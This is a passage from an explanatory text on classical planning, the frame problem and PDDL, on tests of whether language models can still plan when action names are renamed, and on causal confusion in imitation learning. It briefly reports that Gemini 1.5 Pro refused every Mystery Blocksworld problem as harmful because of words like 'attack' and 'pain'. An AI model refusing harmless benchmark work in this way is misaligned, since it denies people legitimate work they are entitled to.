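This rule works like an equation in a structural causal model. By default, every fact keeps its previous value. An action replaces this default mechanism only for the few facts in its effects, just as do(L = lit) replaced the equation for the lamp and left the others alone. An action model is therefore a simple causal model, and a planner can use it to compute the result of a sequence of actions that nobody has tried.

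The third line of the rule does not follow from ordinary logic, even though it looks trivial. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* gives the example of a red object in a house. One rule is that an object painted a given colour has that colour afterwards, and another is that an object moved to a given place is there afterwards. If someone paints the object blue and then moves it to the garden, these rules imply that it is in the garden but not that it is still blue, because neither rules out that moving an object changes its colour.

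A *frame axiom* states that a particular action leaves a particular property unchanged. With M actions and N properties, nearly M × N of these axioms are needed, and the *frame problem* is how to avoid writing them. Blocksworld with 100 blocks has 20,000 actions and 10,201 facts, which make about 204 million action-fact pairs. The action changes the fact in fewer than 100,000 of those pairs. General rules with variables would shorten the list of axioms, but a program would still have to apply them. In *STRIPS*, Nilsson and Fikes (1970) complained that an earlier system might have to prove, after every movement of the robot, that some box had not moved.

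Fikes and Nilsson's answer was to list only what an action changes and assume that everything else stays the same. They also took the updating of states out of the logical proof system. The assumption is a version of what John McCarthy called the common sense law of inertia, which he states in *Circumscription As A Solution to the Frame Problem* (1985) as "Generally, things remain as they were". Fikes and Nilsson later called their own solution vague and flawed, and other researchers took years to make its meaning precise. According to the encyclopedia entry, the technical problem is now more or less solved.

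The convention of leaving unchanged facts unmentioned saves work only if the facts are well chosen. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on. If a model records whether each particle is a fridgeon, switching off the fridge changes an astronomical number of facts, and the convention no longer saves any work.

### Where the comparison with causal models stops

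In the corridor's structural causal model, turning on the power also lights the lamp and opens the door, because the equations for the lamp and the door still apply. An engineer can therefore describe this action by writing only "S = on". Basic STRIPS has no such equations, so the engineer has to list every direct and indirect effect of the action.

It is easy to leave an effect out of an action's description. *PDDL* (Ghallab, Howe and colleagues, 1998) describes a problem in which someone wants to take a briefcase and a dictionary to work but leave a paycheck, which is in the briefcase, at home. Its description of moving the briefcase includes a *conditional effect*, which also moves whatever is inside. Without this effect, a planner could return a plan that takes the paycheck to the office while predicting that it stays at home.

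A planner also avoids confounding, the hardest problem of causal inference. Its model already specifies what happens when the agent intervenes by taking an action, so the planner doesn't have to infer this from logged observations. It also knows every fact about the state, so no unobserved common cause can mislead it. Real robots, however, can face unobserved confounders. *Causal Artificial Intelligence for Robust Robot Reasoning under Uncertainty* (Cannizzaro, 2025) extends a method of planning under uncertainty to environments where such a confounder affects how the state changes.

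A classical planner receives its action model from someone else, although other programs can learn such models, for instance by querying an agent. The planner treats the model as true, so a plan is valid only relative to that model. If the model has the wiring wrong, the planner will still return a plan that is valid under the model, but carrying it out will not open the door.

### Why names make no difference

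Lequen and colleagues define two planning problems as *isomorphic* if renaming the facts and actions of the first can turn it into the second. Each name must have exactly one counterpart, and the preconditions, effects, starting facts and goal must all correspond. They give the example of a Rubik's cube with every blue sticker replaced by light green, every yellow sticker by purple, and so on. Any sequence of turns that solves the original cube also solves the recolored one.

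The two problems' starting states correspond by definition. If two states correspond, an action is possible in the first exactly when its counterpart is possible in the second, because their preconditions correspond. The resulting states also correspond, because the actions' effects do. Repeating this step matches every plan in the first problem with a plan of the same length in the second, and one plan reaches the goal exactly when the other does. Apart from the labels, the two problems therefore have the same *transition system*, which consists of all the states and the actions that lead from one to another.

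A symbolic planner compares names only to see whether they are the same, for example when checking whether a precondition is in the current state. It does not use the meaning of a word like "clear". In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2026) replaced every name in 360 planning tasks with a random string. They list the same scores for three symbolic planners with and without the change (204, 227 and 234 tasks solved), reasoning that renaming does not affect such programs. Renaming lowered the score of every language model that had solved any of the original tasks.

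This guarantee covers which plans are valid, but not which one a planner finds first or how long it takes. Planners often break ties by the order in which the file lists things. Vallati and colleagues shuffled the actions, preconditions and effects in files from a planning competition, which does not change the problems. They found that a good order can make planning up to 25 times faster. In an earlier comparison, *A Critical Assessment of Benchmark Comparison in Planning* (2011), all the planners were sensitive to reordering. On 40% of the problems, the most sensitive planner solved some orderings and failed on others.

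Names can affect the order of actions if a tool sorts them alphabetically. *The Energy Impact of Domain Model Design in Classical Planning* (2026) tests sorting actions by name, among many other changes to planning files. For most combinations of planner and problem, energy use stayed about the same.

### The door with a misleading name

PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, was created for a 1998 planning competition and is the standard notation for planning problems. Ghallab and colleagues explain that it expresses the "physics" of a domain, meaning which actions are possible and what they do, and that its designers deliberately left out advice about which action to use for which goal.

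Here is a small version of the corridor. The action called open-door only lights the lamp, and the action called flip-breaker opens the door.

```
(define (domain corridor)
  (:predicates (in-hall) (in-room) (lamp-lit) (door-open))

  (:action open-door
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (in-hall)
    :effect (lamp-lit))

  (:action flip-breaker
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (in-hall)
    :effect (door-open))

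  (:action walk-through
    :parameters ()
    :precondition (and (in-hall) (door-open))
    :effect (and (in-room) (not (in-hall)))))

(define (problem get-in)
  (:domain corridor)
  (:init (in-hall))
  (:goal (in-room)))
```

To get the door open, a name matcher selects the action called open-door and proposes open-door followed by walk-through. After the first action, the state is {in-hall, lamp-lit}. The plan fails because door-open, a precondition of walk-through, is still false.

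A planner begins with the state {in-hall}, where open-door and flip-breaker are both possible. It computes that open-door gives {in-hall, lamp-lit} and flip-breaker gives {in-hall, door-open}. Only the state with door-open allows walk-through, which gives {in-room, door-open}. The planner therefore returns the plan flip-breaker, walk-through.

A second version of the problem exchanges the two effects, so that open-door opens the door and flip-breaker lights the lamp. The name matcher proposes the same plan as before, and this time it works. The planner recalculates from the new effects and also returns open-door, walk-through, so this version alone can't distinguish the two systems. The original version can, but a system that had learned to always avoid the action with the obvious name would pass it too. A system passes both versions only if its answer depends on the effects.

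The exchange also shows how closely the two tests of structural understanding are connected. Because both actions have the same precondition, exchanging their effects gives the same file as exchanging their names, apart from the order of the entries. The two versions are isomorphic, and the planner's two plans correspond. But in the corridor, the names belong to particular handles on the wall. Rewiring the handles changes which one is correct to pull, while relabelling them does not. The planner gets both cases right if someone updates the file.

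### Reusing old plans

Searching for a plan can be slow, so some programs save plans that worked. In *case-based planning*, a program keeps a library of past problems and their plans. For a new problem, it retrieves a similar case, adapts the old plan to the new objects and circumstances, checks the result, and stores the new plan if it works.

Retrieval usually compares problems by their starting situations and goals. Counting shared names and features takes the least computation, but it has the weaknesses of surface matching. A program can instead compare structure by searching for a renaming that turns one problem into the other, which lets it recognise an old problem under completely new names. Lequen and colleagues extend this to finding one problem inside a larger one. For example, a 2×2×2 Rubik's cube amounts to a 3×3×3 cube without the edge pieces, so any moves that solve the larger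 cube also solve the smaller one if their corners start in the same arrangement.

Structural matching takes more computation than surface matching. Lequen and colleagues prove that deciding whether two planning problems are isomorphic is as hard as deciding whether two networks have the same shape, and no known method for that is always fast. Finding one problem inside another is NP-complete, so the known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case. A program can therefore save time by retrieving cases with a quick comparison, as long as something checks the plan afterwards.

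A retrieved plan must be checked because the starting situation and the goal can match exactly even when the actions have changed. In both versions of the corridor, the robot starts in the hall and wants to be in the room. Suppose the library contains the plan (flip-breaker, walk-through) from before the exchange. Retrieval finds an exact match and returns this plan, which no longer works. The program detects the failure by running the plan through the current action model. Flip-breaker now gives {in-hall, lamp-lit}, but walk-through needs door-open, so the program rejects the plan. The check takes one step of calculation per action and no search. Corrêa and colleagues used a program called VAL to check language models' plans in this way.

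Shakey's software had a more refined method for deciding whether the rest of a plan would still work. For each point in a plan, it computed a *kernel*, the facts that must be true there for the remaining steps to succeed. It started from the goal and worked backwards through the actions, removing the facts that each action adds and putting in that action's preconditions. In the Blocksworld plan, the kernel before step 3 contains ontable(A), ontable(B), clear(A), clear(B), clear(C) and handempty. It leaves out ontable(C), which is true at that point but unnecessary, because the last four steps would still put A on B and B on C if C were standing on a fourth block.

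After each action, Shakey's monitor looked for the latest kernel that was true and continued from there. It could therefore skip a step whose result had already come about by luck, and repeat one that had failed. But kernels depend on the action model used to compute them. Under the old wiring, the kernel at the start of the corridor plan is just {in-hall}, which is still true after the exchange. A monitor with the old kernels would flip the breaker, find the door shut, and flip the breaker again.

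The same danger applies to *macros*, which combine several actions into a single step. A macro for flip-breaker and walk-through has the precondition in-hall and the effect in-room. Vallati and colleagues found that the position of a single macro in a file can change a planner's speed by up to a thousandfold, which is a good reason to keep useful ones. After the exchange, however, the macro's stated effect is false. A plan that uses the old macro would wrongly pass a check against a model that contains it, so one has to rebuild macros from the current actions before checking plans.

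### Planning when the wiring may have changed

All these checks need an up-to-date action model. A robot that returns to the corridor after the weekend may not know whether an electrician has been there. The usual framework for planning with incomplete information is the *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. In a POMDP, actions have probabilistic results, and the agent sees only part of the state and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes. The agent keeps a *belief*, a probability for each possible state, and updates it after every observation.

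Ceriscioli and Mohan (2026), in *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs*, add a causal graph to this framework. Each variable in the state has its own mechanism, which depends on the action and on its direct causes. A change in the environment is a soft intervention σ on one or more mechanisms, and the rest stay as they were. If the planner knows σ, it replaces the affected mechanisms and solves an ordinary POMDP. If not, it keeps a joint belief b(s, σ), which is the probability that the state is s and the change is σ. After taking action a and seeing observation o, it updates this belief:

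b′(s′, σ) ∝ P(o | s′) × Σₛ P(s′ | s, a, σ) × b(s, σ)

The symbol ∝ means one rescales the results to add up to 1. The belief has to cover the door and the breaker jointly because the same observation can be evidence about both. If the robot cannot see the door clearly, a faint draught might mean the door is open, which would suggest that the breaker still works.

Suppose the robot can see the door but not the lamp, and assigns a probability of 0.2 to the two effects having been exchanged. The action that controls the door opens it with probability 0.9 at each attempt, and the other action never does. The robot flips the breaker, and the door stays shut. The joint probability of this result and exchanged wiring is 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and the joint probability of this result and the old wiring is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The probability of an exchange is now 0.2 / 0.28, or about 0.71, so the robot should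 try open-door next. Switching after the first failure opens the door within two attempts 90% of the time, compared with 79% for flipping the breaker twice.

The main result is that the *value function*, which gives the best expected total reward for each belief, is *piecewise linear and convex*, meaning that it is the upper edge of a finite set of straight lines or flat surfaces. Suppose that the robot has one attempt left, gets a reward of 1 if the door opens, and gives probability p to the exchange. Flipping the breaker is worth 0.9 × (1 − p), and open-door is worth 0.9 × p. Each is a straight line, and the value function follows whichever line is higher at each p, which makes a V shape. Standard POMDP algorithms depend on this property because it lets them store the whole function as a list of those lines or surfaces.

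Ceriscioli and Mohan prove that their way of representing uncertainty about an environment preserves this shape for any finite number of steps, which some other representations do not. The proof adds one step at a time. With one step left, each action contributes one linear function of the belief. With more steps left, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the beliefs that could follow. The rescaling in the belief update cancels with the probability of each observation, so the result is again the maximum of a finite set of linear functions. The result also follows from treating σ as another hidden part of the state that never changes during the plan.

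The resulting planning problem is larger, because each linear function now needs a number for every pair of a state and a combination of changes. With 1,000 states and ten mechanisms that may each have changed in one known way, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations, so each function needs about a million numbers instead of a thousand. If the changes vary continuously, no finite table can hold the function exactly. The theorem also doesn't remove an existing difficulty of POMDPs, which is that the number of linear functions can grow explosively. With two actions and two observations, the construction in the proof can produce 2 functions for the last action, then 8, 128 and 32,768 as one plans further ahead. Ceriscioli and Mohan describe the result as keeping planning tractable, but they prove only that the same algorithms still apply. They give no experiments to show how large a problem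 those algorithms could handle.

The planner also needs a list of possible changes before it starts. If the electrician did something that is not on the list, no observation can raise its probability above zero. Some changes on the list may also be impossible to tell apart. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of a fair coin that starts to land heads 75% of the time. The change could be one that turns half of all tails into heads, or one that turns every tail into a head and half of all heads into tails. But if the coin originally landed heads 80% of the time under some other condition, the first change would raise that to 90% and the second would lower it to 60%. An agent that has observed the coin only where it used to be fair cannot predict which will happen.

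## What happens to plans when the names are changed

Changing the names in a problem does not affect a classical planner, but it may affect a language model. A *large language model* is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. Its training text uses words such as "unstack" and "table" in a huge number of sentences about real objects, so the model can propose a sensible plan from the usual associations of those words without working out what the actions in the problem do. Researchers test for this by giving a model the same problems under ordinary names and under meaningless or misleading ones. This version of the renaming test is fair because the renamed problem still states every precondition and effect.

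### One action under two names

The best-known renamed problems are those of Mystery Blocksworld, which gives misleading English names to the actions and facts of Blocksworld. Picking up a block from the table becomes attacking an object:

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| Action | pick up block A | attack object a |
| Preconditions | A is clear, A is on the table, the hand is empty | province a, planet a, harmony |
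| Adds | the hand is holding A | pain a |
| Deletes | all three preconditions | all three preconditions |

Picking up becomes attacking, unstacking becomes feasting, putting down becomes succumbing, stacking becomes overcoming, and "block B is on block C" becomes "object b craves object c". Suppose that b craves c and the goal is for c to crave b. A valid plan is to feast b from c, succumb b, attack c and overcome c from b. In the original terms, the plan is to take B off C, put it on the table, pick up C and put it on B.

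*Obfuscation* replaces names with unrelated words or random strings while keeping the transition system the same. *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Drew McDermott, who put obfuscated domains into the 1998 planning competition to check that the planners did not depend on any particular domain. Mystery Blocksworld belongs to PlanBench, a set of planning tests that members of the same group developed in 2022. The group has also used a version with random strings such as "wio5amhq7814n006", which have no everyday meaning to mislead a model.

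### From GPT-4 to o1

PlanBench's standard set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, which take between 2 and 16 steps to solve. The table shows how many of them three models solved without a worked example in the prompt. The figures for GPT-4 come from the 2023 study, and the others from Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

| Model | Ordinary names | Misleading words | Random strings |
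|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 5 | not reported |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 | 224 |

Valmeekam and colleagues concluded in 2023 that GPT-4's successes probably came from pattern matching, because reasoning should still work when the names are changed. For comparison, 39 out of 50 people solved a Blocksworld problem picked at random from the set, but they saw only the ordinary names, so the result does not show how many people would have failed with the changed names.

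The two versions also differed in how they explained the rules. The ordinary prompt used everyday sentences, such as one saying that a block can be picked up only with an empty hand. The Mystery prompt listed the facts that each action needs and changes. But the names caused most of the drop in performance. When both versions were given as PDDL files with the same layout, GPT-4 solved 106 of the ordinary problems and 3 of the renamed ones. *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers* (Huang and Zhang, 2024) used one sentence template for both versions, and GPT-4o, a later model, solved 33 of 100 ordinary problems and none of 100 renamed ones.

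Misleading words can also cause failures unrelated to planning. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer any of the Mystery problems on the grounds that a response would be harmful. Its safety filter had rated the text as possibly dangerous, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain". Valmeekam and colleagues therefore could not score the model.

Other experiments help show what GPT-4 and GPT-4o were using the names for. Huang and Zhang had GPT-4o translate each description into PDDL, then passed the files to a classical planner, which produced correct plans for 60 of the ordinary problems and 70 of the renamed ones. GPT-4o could therefore extract preconditions and effects from a text full of nonsense, but it failed when it had to chain them together itself. Valmeekam and colleagues found that adding a full translation of the Mystery terms into blocks, hands and tables was little help with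 this chaining, as GPT-4 still solved only 10% of the problems.

Feedback did not help much with the changed names either. In the 2023 study, the plan checker VAL pointed out the errors in GPT-4's failed plans, and GPT-4 had up to 15 chances to correct them. It eventually solved 41 of 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems it had previously failed, but only 5 of 50 Mystery problems. The researchers also gave GPT-4's plans to a classical planner that repairs faulty plans. With ordinary names, the planner needed an average of 8.9 search steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, compared with 15.8 when it started from an empty plan. With misleading names, it needed 16.1 steps when it started from GPT-4's plan, slightly more than from an empty plan.

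The o1-preview model, which OpenAI released in September 2024, writes a long hidden chain of reasoning before it answers. It solved 98% of the problems with ordinary names but only 53% of the same problems with misleading names, though that was still far above what earlier models had achieved with misleading names. It solved 37% when the names were random strings, although some of this further drop may be due to a new prompt format that the researchers introduced at the same time. Its average time per problem rose from 40 seconds with ordinary names to 83 with misleading ones and 111 with random ones. It also did poorly on larger problems with ordinary names, solving only 24% of 110 problems with 6 to 20 blocks.

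### A planner that had learned the words

A model trained specifically on planning problems can depend entirely on names. In *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection*, Huang, Lipovetzky and Cohn (2024) fine-tuned Qwen2-7B, a small open model, on 4,000 solved problems from each of eight domains, described in ordinary English. On new problems of similar length, 98.5% of its Blocksworld plans and all of its Logistics plans were valid. When the researchers obfuscated those two domains, it produced no valid plans, and no *executable* ones either (plans whose actions are all possible when the agent reaches them, whether or not they achieve the goal). The model often repeated irrelevant actions from its training domains, regardless of the problem in the prompt.

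The same model did better on two domains that were missing from its training but had ordinary names. None of its plans were valid there either, but about 20% were executable. Shuffling the sentences in the training problems raised the executable share to 75.5%, presumably because the model could no longer rely on where in the text a rule appeared. Shuffling made no difference on the obfuscated problems. The researchers tried eleven combinations of training methods, including reinforcement learning, in which a model gets a numerical reward for good answers. Every combination scored zero on the obfuscated domains for both validity and executability.

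Blocksworld with unfamiliar names was harder for this model than a different problem in ordinary words. A system that had learned how the actions in Blocksworld fit together should do better on the renamed version than on the different problem, because the renamed version has exactly the structure it trained on.

### Harder tasks and stronger models

Corrêa and colleagues tested more recent models on new tasks, so the models were less likely to have seen the answers in training. They generated 45 tasks in each of eight domains from the 2023 planning competition. The domains include stacking blocks, running a lift, delivering packages and pushing boxes around a grid, as in the video game Sokoban. Some tasks are far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

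Each model got one attempt at each task and could not use tools. The prompt contained the PDDL files, worked examples from two other domains and a list of common mistakes. VAL checked every plan, and the classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The results out of 360 were:

| Planner | Ordinary names | Random strings | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −5.7% |
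| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 | none |

These results overturn the earlier claim that language models cannot plan without familiar words. With every name replaced by a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many tasks as the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, and more than the other two classical planners. It used much more computation than the classical planners, which need only one processor core and often finish in seconds.

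How much a model relies on names is partly separate from how well it plans. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved almost the same number of tasks with ordinary names, but when random strings replaced the names, Gemini solved 142 and DeepSeek only 93. We therefore can't tell from a model's score on ordinary problems how much it relies on the names in them.

The size of the smallest drop is uncertain. Each model attempted each task only once, so scores can vary by chance, and some rose after renaming. In a domain about collecting spanners, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 31 of the 45 tasks with ordinary names and 41 with random ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell in seven of the eight domains, which suggests that its overall loss of 14 tasks was not just luck, but in four of those domains it fell by only one task. GPT-5's loss of 53 tasks and DeepSeek-R1's loss of 64 are much harder to attribute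 to chance.

A drop can also have causes other than a failure to understand the actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro used substantially more *reasoning tokens*, the pieces of text it writes before its answer, on the renamed tasks, and on some it reached the limit of 65,536. Part of the increase may come from copying long strings, which take more tokens than ordinary words. If a model runs out of space while correctly tracking hundreds of such strings, its failure is weak evidence that it misunderstood the rules. But needing more tokens to reach the same answer is also a sign that the model had been relying partly on the ordinary names.

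### Recognising a problem without its names

A model could also keep its score after renaming because it recognises a famous problem from its rules and recalls how to solve it. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning. The model consistently identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport (delivering packages) and Floortile (robots painting a floor) despite the random strings. It never identified the other four domains, Childsnack (making sandwiches for children), Miconic (the lift), Rovers (planetary vehicles) and Spanner.

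If recognition were holding up its score, the model should lose more tasks in the domains that it did not recognise. Adding up the paper's results for each group of four domains gives the following numbers of solved tasks, with ordinary names before the arrow and random strings after it:

| Model | Domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | Domains that it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
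| Gemini 3 Pro | 105 → 91 | 128 → 112 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro lost seven tasks in each group. Corrêa and colleagues take its small losses in the unrecognised domains as evidence that it does more than recall familiar domains, and the equal losses in the two groups support this interpretation. The evidence is not conclusive, because a model's written reasoning may leave out some of what it relies on. This is one reason to look inside the network, as a study of QwQ-32B does.

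GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 show a different pattern. GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved tasks in the domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised and 17% in the others. DeepSeek-R1 lost 76% and 24% respectively. Both models may have learned something about the recognised domains but be able to retrieve it only when given the names. Alternatively, the tasks in these domains may already have been harder for them, since they solved fewer of them under ordinary names, so any extra difficulty made them fail more often. The paper reports recognition only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

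Recognising a domain by its rules is structural matching, and reusing an old solution is sound if the rules match exactly but risky if the match is only approximate. Gemini 3.1 Pro often solved Blocksworld tasks by the well-known method of putting every block on the table and then building the required towers. If a new rule limited the table to ten blocks, a model that recognised Blocksworld but overlooked the rule would produce an invalid plan.

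### Renaming a few names at a time

Replacing all the names at once shows whether they matter, but not how performance changes as they disappear. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, gave the open model Qwen 2.5-72B the same 40 Blocksworld problems five times, with a larger share of the action and fact names replaced by meaningless ones each time:

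| Share of names replaced | Problems solved, out of 40 | Valid plans |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27 | 67.5% |
| 25% | 25 | 62.5% |
| 50% | 19 | 47.5% |
| 75% | 15 | 37.5% |
| 100% | 16 | 40.0% |

The problems had the same solutions at every level, so the researchers attribute the decline to the vocabulary. The decline looks gradual, although 40 problems are too few to establish the shape of the curve. The 95% confidence intervals for the first and last rows, 52% to 80% and 26% to 55%, overlap slightly. The model never declined to answer, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions that were impossible at that point in the plan. Some of these failures may have been sound plans in the wrong vocabulary, because the check rejected any action name that was not in the renamed file.

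A second comparison in the same paper found no drop for Qwen 2.5-72B. On separately generated sets of 40 problems, it solved 30% of ordinary Blocksworld problems and 35% of Mystery Blocksworld ones. The graded experiment is better evidence about names because it used the same problems throughout, but the discrepancy is a reason not to rely on the exact size of its effect. Two smaller models did worse with the Mystery names in the second comparison. Gemma2-9B fell from 40% to 27.5%, and Qwen2.5-14B fell from 40% to zero.

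Debnath and colleagues also state that frontier models, the strongest available, solve fewer than 3% of standard planning benchmarks. They cite the 2023 PlanBench paper for this and did not test any frontier models themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score of 245 out of 360 shows how outdated the figure is. Their experiment used a mid-sized open model, and its results do not carry over to the strongest models.

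### PlanBench near its ceiling

Some newer models have nearly exhausted PlanBench. La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, report the following success rates for two models working without a classical planner:

| Task | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Logistics, ordinary names | 96.8% | 49.3% |
| Logistics, misleading names | 97.5% | 7.3% |
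| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.0% | 33.3% |

Renaming made no visible difference to Gemini 3 Flash in Logistics, but GPT-5.4 lost most of its score. GPT-5.4's other results are also strange. It scored only 21.3% on Depots, another PlanBench domain with ordinary names, and averaged about 28% over the study's four PlanBench tasks. The smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% on PlanBench. This suggests that something about how GPT-5.4 was run held it back, so its scores are poor evidence of what it can do at its best.

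The scoring was also less reliable than in Corrêa and colleagues' study. Each figure is an average over three runs of 50 problems, and GPT-5-mini judged the answers by comparing them with a reference plan. A planning problem often has several valid plans, so a judge can reject a correct plan because it differs from the reference. It can also accept a plan with an impossible step. A validator such as VAL avoids both errors.

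A high score on Mystery Blocksworld means less now than it would have in 2023, even if the scoring is flawless. The misleading vocabulary has stayed the same, and researchers have published both the problems and a full translation into ordinary terms. A model trained on that material could learn that "attack" means "pick up", which would make the renamed problem familiar again. Gemini 3.1 Pro's results on newly generated tasks, with random strings in place of the names, are better evidence that a model can plan without meaningful names.

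La Malfa and colleagues also had the models write PDDL files and pass them to a classical planner, with other copies of the model correcting errors in the files. With this help, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on all three tasks in the table. Like GPT-4o two years earlier, it could describe the problem correctly whatever the names were, but struggled to find the plan itself.

### Changing a rule while keeping the names

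Renaming does not change what any action does, so even a perfect score on renamed problems would satisfy only the first half of the definition of structural understanding. None of the experiments above keeps the names and changes an action's effects. Such a test is easy to build from the three-block problem solved earlier, whose six-step plan begins with unstack(C, A), put-down(C) and pick-up(B).

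Suppose the names stay the same, but unstacking a block now drops it onto the table, where it stays clear, instead of leaving it in the hand. The usual plan fails at its second step, because put-down(C) requires the hand to be holding C. The correct plan omits that step and has five steps. This change of mechanism could not come from renaming, because renaming never alters the length of the shortest plan.

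A model that recites the familiar solution will include put-down(C). One that computes the state after each action will find the hand empty and go straight to picking up B. To find out what a failure means, an experimenter can combine the changed rule with random names:

| | Original rules | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary names | Names and memory both suggest the right plan | Names and memory both suggest the old plan |
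| Random strings | Only memory of the rules can suggest the right plan | Memory of similar rules can suggest the old plan |

A model that fails only when the changed rule is stated with ordinary names is probably relying on what those names usually mean. If it fails on the changed rule with either set of names, it may be recognising Blocksworld from its structure and recalling the usual solution. The changed problems must also be about as hard as the originals, or the comparison will measure difficulty instead. Researchers can check this by solving both sets with a classical planner.

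A language model paired with a classical planner should pass this test if the model copies the changed rule into the PDDL file. But the model might write the standard Blocksworld rules from memory, and the planner would then return the old plan. GPT-4o's 70 correct plans on Mystery Blocksworld show that it can copy unfamiliar rules from a prompt, but the names in those problems gave no cue to use the standard rules.

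The closest experiment in these studies keeps the names and the actions but changes the goal. Valmeekam and colleagues took 100 Blocksworld problems and made each goal impossible by adding a condition, such as requiring D to be on C when C also had to be on D. The o1-preview model correctly identified 27% of the problems as unsolvable. It returned an empty plan without explanation for 19% and a full plan, necessarily wrong, for 54%.

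In one case, o1's explanation for its wrong answer was that A was on C because A was on B and B was on C. That is normal English, but in Blocksworld on(A, C) is true only when A rests directly on C. Random strings remove this source of confusion, yet o1-preview did worse with them. It identified only 16% of the impossible problems and gave full plans for 79%. It also labeled 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible, which it had never done under ordinary names.

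## How learned policies come to follow the wrong features

The planning problems in these experiments came with a description of what every action does, but many robots learn without one. In *imitation learning*, an *expert* (a person or another program) performs a task many times, and a neural network learns a policy from the recordings. The simplest method, *behavioural cloning*, trains the network to predict the expert's action from what was observable at that moment. The recordings show what the expert did in each situation, but not which parts of the situation the expert was responding to.

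### A light that predicts braking

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known example. A network learns to drive from pictures that show both the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The driver brakes because of pedestrians, but the network learns to brake when the light is on, so it drives badly. The same network would learn to drive well if the dashboard were covered during training.

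In a made-up example, a camera takes ten frames a second, and the driver brakes for two seconds out of every 20. Each cycle has 200 frames, 20 of them with the brake on. The light in each frame reflects the driver's previous action, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is right in 198 frames and wrong only in the two where the driver starts to brake or lets go. A network that has to recognise pedestrians in a blurry picture might be right in 194. Training favours whatever predicts best, which is the light. Testing on new recordings doesn't expose the problem, because the light predicts braking just as well there.

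When the network takes over the car, the brake is off, so the light is off too. The policy therefore doesn't brake, and the light stays off. In the recordings, the expert always pressed the pedal first, but no one does that when the network is driving.

De Haan and colleagues call this failure *causal confusion*. In their causal graph, what the driver saw and did at the previous moment is a confounder because it affects both the light and the driver's next action. If an experimenter switched the light on and off by hand, the driver would ignore it. The policy causes the distribution shift because its own actions now generate its inputs.

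### More information, worse control

To test for this, de Haan and colleagues trained networks to imitate experts on five standard control tasks: getting an underpowered car up a hill (MountainCar), making a simulated one-legged robot hop (Hopper), and playing the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. In one condition, the network also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number or as a symbol on the game screen. The other condition replaced the number with random noise or removed the symbol. The network designs and demonstrations were the same in both.

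All the policies predicted the expert's actions on unseen recordings with almost no error. But the ones that could see the previous action either needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as the others or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra symbol predicted the expert better but played worse.

A policy can learn to follow the wrong features even when nobody has added a misleading input. The paper reprints results from Dequan Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's recent positions. Including the record lowered the prediction error on unseen data from 0.989 to 0.834. But when the policies drove in the game, it reduced the distance driven from 269 to 145 and raised the average number of collisions from 3.4 to 6.5. The collision counts varied widely, so the size of that difference is uncertain.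 Recent positions can help a driver judge speed, but they also reveal what the driver has just done.

### What the recordings leave open

One can split an observation into u, the features that cause the right action, and v, a *shortcut*, which predicts the right action in training but does not cause it. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, write the condition for a good policy as

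P(a | u, v) = P(a | u)

where a is the action. For a given u, changing v should make no difference to what the policy does. This is the renaming test with v as the irrelevant feature.

Suppose a robot learns to pick up a cup from demonstrations all filmed by a camera on the left, and to pick up a sheet of paper from demonstrations all filmed by a camera on the right. The condition requires the instruction "pick up the cup" to produce the same behaviour from either camera, but the recordings never pair that instruction with the right-hand camera. A policy that follows the instruction and a policy that uses only the camera angle therefore predict the same action on every recording. As in the corridor example, more data of the same kind cannot distinguish the two policies.

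In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) suggest that training usually favours the feature that varies most between groups of recordings, since networks tend to learn simple patterns first. In the robot data they analysed, the images differed much more between groups than the instructions did.

The brake light case is slightly different because the driving recordings contain exceptions to the shortcut, at the start and end of each stretch of braking. These exceptions are too few to outweigh the errors the network makes in recognising pedestrians.

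### Robots that follow the scene instead of the instruction

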